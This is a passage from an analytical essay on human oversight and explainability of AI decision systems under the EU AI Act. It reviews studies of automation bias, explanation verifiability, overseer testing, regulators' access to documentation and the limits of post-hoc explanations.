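| Officer sees the score | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| Officer sees the score and an explanation | 25 | 18 | 93 |

In 1,000 decisions, the model makes 100 errors. Without an explanation, the officer catches 40 of them but also overrides 5 percent of the model's 900 right answers, which adds 45 errors. The total is then 105, so the bank would have done better without him. With an explanation, he accepts more of the model's answers, and the total falls to 93. But he is a weaker check on the model, because he now misses 75 of its errors instead of 60.

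If an explanation were so convincing that the officer never overrode an output, errors would fall from 105 to 100, but there would be no oversight. An experimenter who measured only the accuracy of the final decisions would report that the explanation had helped.

The condition also becomes harder to meet as models improve. With an error rate of 10 percent, the officer must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one, and with an error rate of 1 percent, more than 99 times as likely. The formula gives all errors equal weight, though they may not be equally bad. The officer without an explanation would break even if the errors he corrected were, on average, one-eighth more serious than those he introduced.

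The made-up figures resemble some real ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars to judge whether the prices in 16 listings were reasonable. All of them saw advice from a language model, which was set up to be right in exactly 75 percent of cases, and some also saw a short written explanation. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8 percent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 percent, so overriding added about twice as many errors as it removed. The condition failed in all four versions of the experiment. Average accuracy ranged from 61.8 to 66.9 percent, well below the 75 percent that people would have reached by always agreeing.

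Explanations slightly improved the final decisions because people agreed more often with a machine that was usually right. People followed correct advice 74.6 percent of the time with explanations and 69.9 percent without. They overrode wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time with explanations and 40.0 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations made people better or worse at catching errors.

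Some participants also saw two further verdicts, one that the model had reached from the photographs alone and one from the car's specifications alone. In this experiment the overall advice was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct. People nonetheless took it as confirmation, and made little use of disagreement. Seeing the separate verdicts made them worse at catching the model's mistakes. They overrode wrong advice in 35.8 percent of cases, compared with 41.9 percent for those who didn't see the verdicts.

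### Automation bias and the effect of adding reasons

Psychologists first documented automation bias in settings such as aviation, long before current AI. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes it as mainly a failure of attention with many causes, including tiredness, workload, screen design, and whether people must answer for the outcome.

The effect can be large even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Expertise gave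 only partial protection, as very experienced readers fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. The product was simulated and its errors were frequent, so these figures don't carry over directly to a clinic.

In an influential 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether it was right or wrong, though one might hope that a bad reason would alert a careful reader to an error. Participants judged whether reviews were positive and answered logic questions with help from a system about as accurate as they were. Teams of people and AI did better than either alone, but explanations added nothing to what people gained from seeing the system's answer and its level of confidence.

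In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations could protect clinicians from a deliberately biased model. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. The biased model's predictions lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which highlight the parts of the patient's X-ray that most influenced the model, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance.

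A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with AI performed worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both where people alone outperformed the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people. This fits the override condition, because people who are weaker than the model at a task will often overrule it when it is right.

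Language models can now write fluent explanations on request, and that fluency might help or harm oversight. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to judge either whether students would pass a course or whether people earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70 percent of the time. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the rest also read an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanations made no significant difference to participants' accuracy. People who read neutral explanations followed the model significantly more often than people who saw only the prediction.

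Marusich and colleagues then looked separately at the model's right and wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction followed right ones more often than wrong ones, so they had some sense of when to doubt the model. Explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones. Participants didn't learn to discount the explanations, even though they found out after every answer whether they had been right. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than their main results.

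### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it makes the answer easier to verify, and that this is why explanations so often disappoint.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. An AI system says that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Someone who sees only this answer must either trust it or solve the maze themselves, in which case the advice has saved no work. If the system also shows the path, the person can trace it and notice if it runs through a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. Even in the maze, a path that runs through a wall shows only that the explanation is wrong. The answer may still be right, because another path may exist. And if the question were which of three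 exits is nearest, one path would not be enough to check the answer, because the reader would need to compare paths to all three.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in 2023 in five experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI system. Their premise was that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of finding it themselves. When the mazes were hard and the explanation made checking much easier, people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers.

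Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, and by whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Neither was true in 21 cases, and both were true in five, including the mazes and some factual questions where the explanation quoted a reliable source. The remaining three, two of them from Bansal and colleagues, were ambiguous because people had done just as well with only the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is very clean, perhaps partly because Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were public. Doing better than both the person and the AI alone is also a demanding standard, and an explanation could improve oversight without meeting it.

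Most of the 21 failures involved feature attributions or highlighted words. Fok and Weld give two reasons why exposing a model's reasoning so rarely helps. A plausible reason for a wrong answer reassures the reader, and if the model reaches a right answer for a bad reason, the reader may reject the answer or at best has to solve the problem from scratch.

They also argue that, for a single decision, whether an explanation is faithful matters less than whether people can use it to verify the answer. Someone may solve a puzzle by intuition and then write down a proof. The proof doesn't show how they found the answer, but anyone can use it to check that the answer is right. Drafters of explainability requirements tend to conflate being faithful with being useful for verification. A faithful feature attribution may help an engineer looking for faults in a model, or an overseer learning over many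 months how it tends to behave, and still be of little use to a loan officer reviewing a single application.

Lending is a difficult case on this account because the model is making a forecast, and no explanation can let a loan officer verify that an applicant will default. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications that receive the same recommendation, after which one borrower repays and the other doesn't. Nobody could have known to follow the advice in one case and reject it in the other. Some of the 100 errors in the example above will be bad luck of this kind, which no explanation could help the officer catch. He can verify the facts behind the forecast, such as whether the debt exists. Explanations could therefore help him a great deal if the model's mistakes come mostly from bad records, but they will help very little if the mistakes come mostly from the unpredictability of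 people's lives.

More recent experiments support the general idea, with some complications. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first asked 27 people to work out the missing picture in visual patterns. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could revise their own answer after each step. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8 percent after the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation.

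The researchers then compared several kinds of help, with 20 people in each group and an AI system that was right 60 percent of the time. On visual puzzles, no kind of help was significantly better than the AI's answer alone. On logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, the results were very different:

| Help with LSAT questions | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
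|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

These questions have several possible answers, so *d* has to be the share of wrong answers that people replace with the right one, not just reject. With the AI's answer alone, people corrected 11 percent of all answers and spoiled 22.5 percent, so the condition failed. With AI-written explanations, they corrected 19 percent and spoiled about 6.5 percent, so it held. Supporters of explainability requirements hope for this kind of result, in which people get better at both accepting right answers and fixing wrong ones.

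A reader can check a logical argument line by line, unlike a heatmap over a visual puzzle, so the contrast fits Fok and Weld's account. But they had classified the explanations in Bansal and colleagues' logic questions as ones that people couldn't use to verify the answer. Either that classification was wrong or newer explanations are easier to check than older ones. It is also unclear why AI-written explanations worked so much better than expert ones. Each group had 20 people, so the result needs repeating before anyone bases a rule on it. Even in the best group, people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

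The evidence from medicine is more ambiguous. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 2026). Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The researchers conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

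Their detailed figures offer only weak support for this conclusion. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised the accuracy of its diagnoses from 75 to 80 percent. When the researchers looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer made a significant difference, although this also excluded cases where it might have mattered most. A separate analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness did still favour the reasoning. But when both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4 percent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 percent without, so there is little sign that the reasoning helped them catch more errors. They did much worse with a third format, which listed five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, following the top diagnosis 80 percent of the time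 when both it and its explanation were wrong.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heatmaps and other feature attributions often improved clinicians' opinion of a system, but their effect on decisions was unclear. In several studies, explanations that showed similar past cases or used familiar medical concepts improved both opinions and decisions. Ud Din and colleagues described the evidence as methodologically fragile and treated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. If a provider asks a few doctors whether they like its heatmaps, their answers will probably be favourable but will be weak evidence that the heatmaps help with oversight.

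### Hiring and lending professionals

Most of these experiments used volunteers or doctors. One by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, is much closer to the case of the refused loan. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to or hire.

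The applicants were real people whom the researchers had tested earlier. To simulate work, the applicants added up numbers for five minutes, and to simulate borrowing, they received money and decided how much to return. The professionals earned more if they chose people who had added more sums or returned more money. About a third of the professionals decided alone, another third had advice from a "generic" AI system that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest had advice from a "fair" one that didn't.

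Everyone who received AI advice also saw an explanation, which used plus or minus signs to show how each of an applicant's characteristics affected the grade. With the generic system, a professional might see two pluses beside "Male" for one applicant and two minuses beside "Female" for the other. The researchers had also told these professionals that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate.

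The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one. Those who decided without advice favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the discriminatory one. The professionals' own preferences influenced their decisions about as much with advice as without it, so both human and machine bias affected the outcome.

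No group saw advice without an explanation, so we can't tell from the experiment whether explanations increased or reduced discrimination. It does show that a clear explanation and an explicit warning together weren't enough. The objectionable reason was on the screen in plain words, so these overseers didn't need to infer a hidden flaw from a confusing heatmap.

The professionals often overrode the AI system's advice, but they didn't aim their overrides at the discriminatory recommendations. Even when the system graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice. Following every recommendation from either system would have earned most of the professionals more money, so they had a financial reason to go along with the biased one,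 as employees of a real bank might.

In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 volunteers from the experiment saw themselves as representing their employer and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The project's full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), concludes that overseers often go along with an AI system's biases when these fit the organisation's norms and goals. An explanation that shows an officer that the model counted an applicant's gender against her can't make him willing to overrule the output.

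### Green's objection and the replies

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, raised a broader objection to oversight rules. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argued that, on the evidence, people can't do what the policies ask of them. As a result, in his view, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who has the final say, and can blame that official if something goes wrong. Madeleine Clare Elish had earlier coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control.

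The objection also applies to explanations. An official who approved a wrong output with an explanation on the screen will look more careless than one who had only a score. So the explanation may increase the official's share of the blame without increasing the chance of catching the error.

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. He would then let the public review this justification before the agency goes ahead.

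#### Testing whether oversight works

One reply is to test oversight before relying on it. The article in The Parliament Magazine had called for the AI Act to make such tests mandatory. The Act requires effective oversight but doesn't prescribe an experiment to demonstrate it. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways an auditor might assess oversight. One is a checklist that includes whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseer has been told about automation bias. The other is an experiment in which overseers work with the system for a while and the auditor measures how many faulty outputs they catch and how accurately they override.

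*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes questions that a detailed checklist could contain, such as how the system alerts overseers to outputs they may need to override, how the organisation records overrides, and whether more than one person oversees each case. These are sensible questions, but an organisation could answer all of them well and still have overseers who add more errors than they remove. Experiments would reveal this, but they are expensive, their results may not transfer from one workplace to another, and it isn't clear how often to repeat them. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist, and running an experiment where the checklist doesn't give a clear result. They warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant.

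The override condition implies that an overseer can reduce errors in an experiment but increase them at work, if the experiment includes a higher share of wrong outputs. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that an auditor gives a loan officer 200 past applications and includes 50 wrong outputs to avoid a long wait for mistakes. The officer overrides 20 of the 50 wrong outputs and 12 of the 150 right ones. Errors fall from 50 to 42, and he passes. At the bank, however, the model is wrong in only 100 of every 1,000 cases. If he behaves the same way there, he will correct 40 errors and add 72, so errors will rise from 100 to 132. An auditor therefore has to measure *d* and *f* separately and combine them with the error rate the officer will meet at work. Even that may overestimate his performance, since people who have just seen many mistakes are probably more alert than people who haven't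 seen one for a week.

Proving a failure afterwards is even harder. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision will rarely prove automation bias, because an unbiased person might have made the same mistake. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the conditions of oversight and look for signs such as overly quick approvals.

Laux and Ruschemeier also identify a mismatch in the Act. It explicitly requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but the deployer controls many of the causes, such as workload and training. A provider might read this as a duty to put a warning in the manual. They argue that it should instead mean taking measures that make the bias less likely, and that technical standards should refer to the latest research.

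#### Training overseers and redesigning their work

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends another remedy, which is to include cases where the system is known to be wrong in training, so that overseers get used to disagreeing with it. This seems more promising than general experience, which reduced the effect of bad suggestions on the radiologists but left it large. But training people only to distrust the system would be a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias can lead people to discount good outputs. In the override condition, this means a higher *f*, which does great damage when most outputs are right.

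Designers can also change when and how people see the machine's advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-supported fact-checking, divides such remedies into those that get people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. A bank could require the officer to record his own judgement before seeing the score, or show him evidence for and against lending without a recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overseers should have to give a documented reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, because otherwise agreeing is always less work. According to Mishra and colleagues, earlier studies found that making people think before accepting advice reduces overreliance but requires more effort from them.

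The other kind of remedy includes showing how confident the model is, so that a bank can direct its officers' attention to doubtful cases. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate answers to their visual puzzles would have been if a rule had accepted the AI's answer whenever it clearly favoured one option, and kept the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5 percent, compared with 60.5 percent when people decided every case themselves with the same information. The rule was applied only to answers already collected, so it still needs a proper trial. But it makes sense under the override condition, because the AI is wrong more often in doubtful cases, and an overseer who sees only those can make more mistakes of his own and still improve the results.

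Gaudeul and colleagues recommend looking beyond the individual overseer. They want organisations to give guidance on when to override, let people justify their overrides, and monitor the decisions that people and AI systems produce together. Such monitoring would have revealed the preference for men in their experiment, even though no single choice between two applicants proved it.

These replies answer Green's objection only where someone has shown that the overseers catch enough errors. If a test shows that they don't, and neither training nor a different screen changes the result, the bank can't defend the system by pointing to the officer or the explanation. It would need another way to protect applicants, such as checking their records before the model scores them, or a reason to think the model is good enough without a human check.

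## Explanations that let regulators and companies check compliance

A loan officer sees one application at a time, so he can miss a fault that shows up only across thousands of them. Regulators can look for such patterns, and the EU AI Act gives them documents, data and inspection powers to do so. Most of the material they use to establish whether a company has obeyed the law comes from the company itself.

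Suppose the software company replaces its points formula with a model that has 300 inputs, and a women's organisation complains to the financial regulator that banks using the model turn down too many women. The Act sets out the steps for handling such a complaint, but no authority has handled one under the Act's high-risk rules, which don't apply yet.

### From the company's file to a regulator's finding

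The inspector starts with the company's technical documentation, which contains test results and a description of how the model works. The results might show that the model predicts repayment as accurately for younger applicants as for older ones. If the company never compared men with women, the results won't help with this complaint, but the description, a global explanation, may suggest what to test. If it lists "months of unbroken employment" among the most influential inputs, the inspector has reason to suspect that women who took time off to raise children lose points for it, and knows which comparison to make next.

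The file has to describe the model that the banks currently use. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training chapter on European data protection and AI law, gives the example of a hospital whose documents omit a change to the model behind a diagnostic tool. The authority might then order safeguards that are irrelevant to the current model. Some changes also oblige the company to assess its system again. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the company did not plan for in its first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

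The documentation describes the model in general. Article 12 also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and these logs cover what the model did on particular days. The article lists what the logs must contain only for certain biometric systems. For others, it gives only the logs' purposes, such as spotting risks. A log might show that version 2.1 of the model scored an applicant at 450 on 3 March and that the officer accepted the score, but not why she got 450. If the log also holds her data, and the company has kept version 2.1, the inspector can run the application again, changing one input at a time to see how this affects the score. This produces a local explanation that doesn't depend on the company's account. Rerunning the application may not be possible for long, because logs must be kept for a minimum of only six months, compared with ten years for the documentation.

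Before selling the system, the company must also carry out a conformity assessment to show whether the system meets the Act's high-risk requirements. For credit scoring, the company does this itself under Article 43. It checks its quality management, compares its documentation with the requirements, confirms that it built the system as documented, and signs a declaration. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, are involved mainly with some biometric systems and with products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

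In this assessment, the company has to assess the explanations themselves. It must be satisfied that a loan officer can interpret the scores, which accuracy figures cannot show. An experiment with loan officers could show this, but a company may simply argue that its explanation screen is clear enough. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, regards the heavy reliance on self-assessment as a limit on the whole scheme. National authorities have a very wide range of systems to oversee, and for many of these the company's own assessment may be the only one.

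Once the system is on the market, a market surveillance authority can investigate it. For a bank's credit model, this is normally the financial regulator. According to Söderlund, these authorities have very broad powers to demand technical specifications and data, enter premises and inspect without warning. For high-risk systems, Article 74(12) also gives them full access to the provider's documentation and to the data sets used to train, validate and test the system. Article 74(13) sets stricter conditions for access to source code. The authority must give reasons, need the code to assess compliance, and have first exhausted the tests and checks it can make with the data and documents, or found them insufficient.

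Suppose the inspector's tests confirm that the model approves 60 percent of the men who apply and 50 percent of the women. According to *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a data protection authority in this position can order a technical fix, order organisational changes or conclude that the system can't be saved. The right choice depends on what causes the gap. If it comes from the way the model counts employment, the company may be able to change the model. If bank staff have been entering parental leave as unemployment, the model may be sound and the banks need new instructions. The inspector can't tell these cases apart by measuring the gap, but can with an explanation of how it arises.

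Under Article 77, equality bodies and other authorities that enforce fundamental rights can also obtain the documentation when they need it for their work. If the documentation isn't enough to determine whether someone has broken the law, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. Together, Articles 74 and 77 suggest that authorities should start with documents, then move to tests, and then to code. The Act's drafters evidently expected authorities to do most of their work without reading the model itself.

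### Where the European standards stand

It is still unclear how much explanation the company's file should contain, partly because the technical standards are unfinished. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write them. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists logging, transparency and human oversight among their subjects. If a company follows a harmonised standard, meaning one whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the company meets the requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity").

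The standards organisations missed their first deadline, in April 2025, and an extended one that August. By 21 October 2026 they had completed one harmonised standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that the Commission announced the standard's publication in the Official Journal on 19 October. The standard covers how a provider organises its work, so a company could follow it closely without learning how interpretable a credit score has to be.

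Three drafts, on logging, transparency and human oversight, deal more directly with that. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed them as still under development in July, along with a document on conformity assessment. The transparency draft will contain terminology, requirements and guidance for all sectors, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Because it is so general, even the finished version may leave a credit-scoring company to work out what a loan officer needs to see. An international specification on the aims and methods of explainability has existed since 2025, but following it brings no presumption of conformity.

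Because the Act's wording is so open, CEN and CENELEC, the private organisations writing the standards, will settle much of what "sufficiently transparent" means in practice. In July 2025 a campaign group complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission wasn't doing enough to make their work open and accountable. The Ombudsman found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission reviews the substance of each standard before approving it and is working to involve civil society more, but she suggested ways it could press the two organisations to be more transparent.

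### Why a provider's explanation is weak evidence

A company under investigation gains most from an explanation that leaves nothing to challenge. Bordt and colleagues contrast such adversarial situations with cooperative ones, where everyone wants the most informative explanation. Their example of a cooperative situation is a company developing a skin cancer tool with the doctors who will use it.

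Evidence can be useful even when the party providing it has an interest in the result. Businesses prepare their own accounts for the tax office, which relies on them because it can compare the figures with invoices and bank statements. But there is often no comparable record to check a post-hoc explanation against.

Even with the simple points formula, the main reason for a refusal depends on whom the bank compares the applicant with. The refused applicant scored 450. Compared with the average applicant, she lost 45 points for debt and 40 for her missed payment, so debt was the main reason. If the bank instead compares her with the average applicant of her own age, who also has no missed payments but spends 30 percent of income on debt, she loses 30 points for debt and 40 for the missed payment, so the missed payment is the main reason. Both calculations are correct, and the formula doesn't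 determine which comparison to use.

Complex models add a further ambiguity, because their inputs act in combination. Imagine a model in which high debt alone costs an applicant nothing, a missed payment alone costs nothing, and the two together cost 60 points. There are several reasonable ways to divide the 60 points between them:

| Way of measuring each input's contribution | High debt | Missed payment |
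|---|---|---|
| Remove it from the applicant's file and see how many points she regains | 60 | 60 |
| Add it to a clean file and see how many points the file loses | 0 | 0 |
| Add the two in both possible orders and average the losses | 30 | 30 |

The last row describes the idea behind SHAP, one of the most widely used explanation methods. One advantage of SHAP is that the shares add up to the total. LIME, the best-known method of fitting a simple formula around one case, gives answers that depend on how wide an area around the case the formula has to fit. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues reported in 2022 that popular methods often give conflicting explanations of the same output, and that practitioners mostly use rules of thumb to choose between them.

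No later event can show which explanation method was right. A bank that predicts a default can check whether the borrower repays, but it can never observe whether debt "really" lowered the applicant's score by 60 points or 30. The company can therefore pick a convenient explanation, as Bordt and colleagues warn, and an outsider cannot detect it. Lenders and employers typically use dozens or hundreds of inputs, which gives them even more explanations to choose from.

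An inspector can easily check a counterfactual explanation by lowering the applicant's debt in the file, running the model and seeing if the answer changes. But Bordt and colleagues argue that such checks show at best that an explanation is consistent with the model's decisions, and that they tend to make the explanation redundant. An inspector who can run the model as often as necessary might as well test its decisions directly.

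This argument is convincing about proof but less so about investigation. An inspector facing 300 inputs needs a place to start, and an attribution that ranks employment history near the top provides one, even if another method would have ranked it fifth. A regulator could also prescribe one method and one comparison group for every lender, much as accounting rules prescribe how to value stock. That would take the choice away from the company and make explanations comparable across banks, though it wouldn't make the prescribed method's answer true. Bordt and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to leave the user of a black box no discretion has to forbid black boxes and require models that are readable or otherwise constrained.

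### Explanation in place of disclosure

In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) raise a more basic objection to treating explanation as if it were transparency. Under what they call a logic of disclosure, transparency originally meant that outsiders could see the thing itself, such as a report or the minutes of a meeting. They see a logic of communication taking over in debates about AI, in which the organisation under scrutiny describes what it keeps hidden and nobody outside checks the description. Once a company has explained its model, disclosing the model can seem unnecessary, so a duty to explain may protect secrecy.

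They begin with a scandal in the Netherlands, where the tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess claims for childcare benefit. It disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and the state took thousands of children into foster care. Officials reportedly justified decisions by saying that the algorithm had made them. They told people who tried to challenge the system that they could not access its inputs. The country's data protection authority later found that those inputs included whether the claimant was a Dutch citizen. Anyone who saw the list of inputs could have asked why citizenship was on it. A polished explanation from the tax authorities would have been a much less reliable way to learn that the system used citizenship, because they would have chosen what to mention.

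Busuioc and colleagues thought the draft Act had more to do with secrecy than with visibility. The best answer to them is that authorities can see what the public can't. Frank Pasquale, an American legal scholar, named this arrangement "qualified transparency", in which an expert body gets full access to a system and has a legal duty to keep what it learns confidential. Söderlund argues that the adopted Act puts this idea into effect, because Article 74 gives authorities access and Article 78 imposes a duty of confidentiality that covers trade secrets and source code. Such access also deals with opacity that comes from secrecy rather than complexity, as when the owner of a simple decision tree keeps it secret.

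Besides access, according to Söderlund, the authority needs technical and social expertise, independence from outside pressure, and the power to impose penalties. Some models remain hard to understand even with full access. In those cases the authority must still rely on the explanation methods described in the previous section, although it can at least choose and run them itself.

Giving regulators confidential access addresses the complaint that nobody checks companies' accounts of their systems. It helps the public less, because they must now trust the regulator instead of the company. Söderlund cites a case from Pasquale in which the US Federal Trade Commission investigated whether Google had manipulated its search results to favour its own services. The agency dropped the investigation despite a recommendation to sue, and published only a short statement, so outsiders couldn't tell whether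 the decision was sound. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google 2.42 billion euros after pursuing similar allegations. A regulator could reduce the public's need to take its decisions on trust by publishing its findings and reasons, which it can often do without revealing how the model works.

Busuioc and colleagues defend disclosure strongly, but they value transparency as a means to other goals. They describe it as a first step that achieves little unless courts, parliaments or regulators use the information to demand answers. They object to explanation because they think it serves accountability badly.

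### Whether tests could replace explanations

Regulators would have little use for explanations if tests alone could establish compliance. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London made an influential argument of this kind, using examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully knowing why it helps. Evidence that the drugs work justifies prescribing them. London argued that where knowledge of causes is patchy, it can be more important to verify that a system's results are accurate than to explain how it produces them.

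The women's complaint fits well with Maya Krishnan's argument that interpretation is only one way to achieve non-discrimination. The inspector found the gap between 60 and 50 percent by counting decisions, which did not require understanding any of the 300 inputs.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, strengthen the case against post-hoc explanations. They argue that such explanations are not unique, are produced only after the fact, and are insincere in the sense that a second algorithm composes them to fit the first one's output and may not identify what actually led to it. They note that American courts may uphold a public agency's decision only on the grounds it relied on when it acted, which rules out justifications of this type. In a 2021 article in *Science*, they and two colleagues urged regulators of medical AI to concentrate on safety and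 effectiveness and to put more products through clinical trials. In the 2023 article, however, Babic and Cohen defend readable models as the alternative to post-hoc explanations, while accepting that these models are sometimes less accurate. They support those who want more testing and less explanation, but they don't claim that testing is sufficient.

#### What tests can miss

A test covers only the conditions that testers think to include. Thirty yes-or-no inputs can occur in more than a billion combinations, and the credit model has 300 inputs. Testers therefore check only a sample, which can miss rare faults. As a rule of thumb, if a model makes no serious mistakes in *n* randomly chosen cases, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. So a model that makes none in a thousand cases could still have a rate of about 0.3 percent, or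 3,000 serious mistakes in a million applications. The calculation also assumes that future applicants resemble those in the sample.

Sometimes the test data contain the same flaw as the model. Researchers usually check a model on records held back while building it. For the pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk, this check would have been reassuring, because asthmatic patients in the held-back records also survived more often. Doctors noticed the problem because they could read the rule. A clinical trial might also have revealed it, but only by sending asthmatic patients home to see what happened to them.

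These are good arguments for readable models but much weaker ones for post-hoc explanations. Anyone who reads the points formula can see that more debt never raises an applicant's score, even in cases no tester has tried. A local explanation describes the model's behaviour around one applicant and guarantees nothing about the next, so an inspector who relies on a sample of local explanations faces the same problem as one who relies on a sample of test results.

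London's examples are also limited. Doctors rely on aspirin partly because the drug stays the same from year to year and researchers have observed its effects in enormous numbers of people. But a software company may change a credit model several times a year, and each version needs new evidence.

#### Whether the reason was acceptable

The other difficulty is legal, because a gap between men and women doesn't by itself prove that a lender has broken the law. Under EU equality law, a neutral-looking rule that puts women at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the lender can show that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving a legitimate aim. So to reach a finding, the inspector needs to know which rule produced the gap and what justification the lender can offer for that rule.

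Tests can supply part of this. The inspector could have the model rescore every application with employment history held constant. If the model then approved 57 percent of men and 56 percent of women, employment history would account for most of the gap. That result would also be an explanation, and the inspector would not have to trust the company to get it. Another test could show how much worse the model predicts repayment when it ignores employment history.

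If it predicts slightly worse, someone still has to decide whether a small gain in accuracy justifies the disadvantage to women, and whether the company could have achieved the same gain more fairly. Test results can't settle either question, because the answers depend on what the company was trying to do, what alternatives it had and how much weight the law gives to each side.

The records that Selbst and Barocas want developers to keep are meant for this purpose. Their proposal separates two problems that are often confused. A model is *inscrutable* if nobody can follow its rules, and *nonintuitive* if people can follow the rules but can't see why they should hold. Explanation methods address only inscrutability. They might show that a model penalises people who apply for loans late at night, but not whether it is sensible for a lender to do so. That depends on the choices and constraints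 behind the model, many of which can't be seen in the finished product, so developers must write them down. A record showing that they worked carefully can sometimes justify a rule that looks strange.

The technical documentation that the Act requires helps somewhat with this, since it covers design choices and trade-offs. In the women's case, the inspector would look for evidence that the company noticed the effect of career breaks, tried a version of the model without employment history and recorded how much accuracy that version lost. If the file shows that the company never considered the question, the company will struggle to argue that the rule was necessary.

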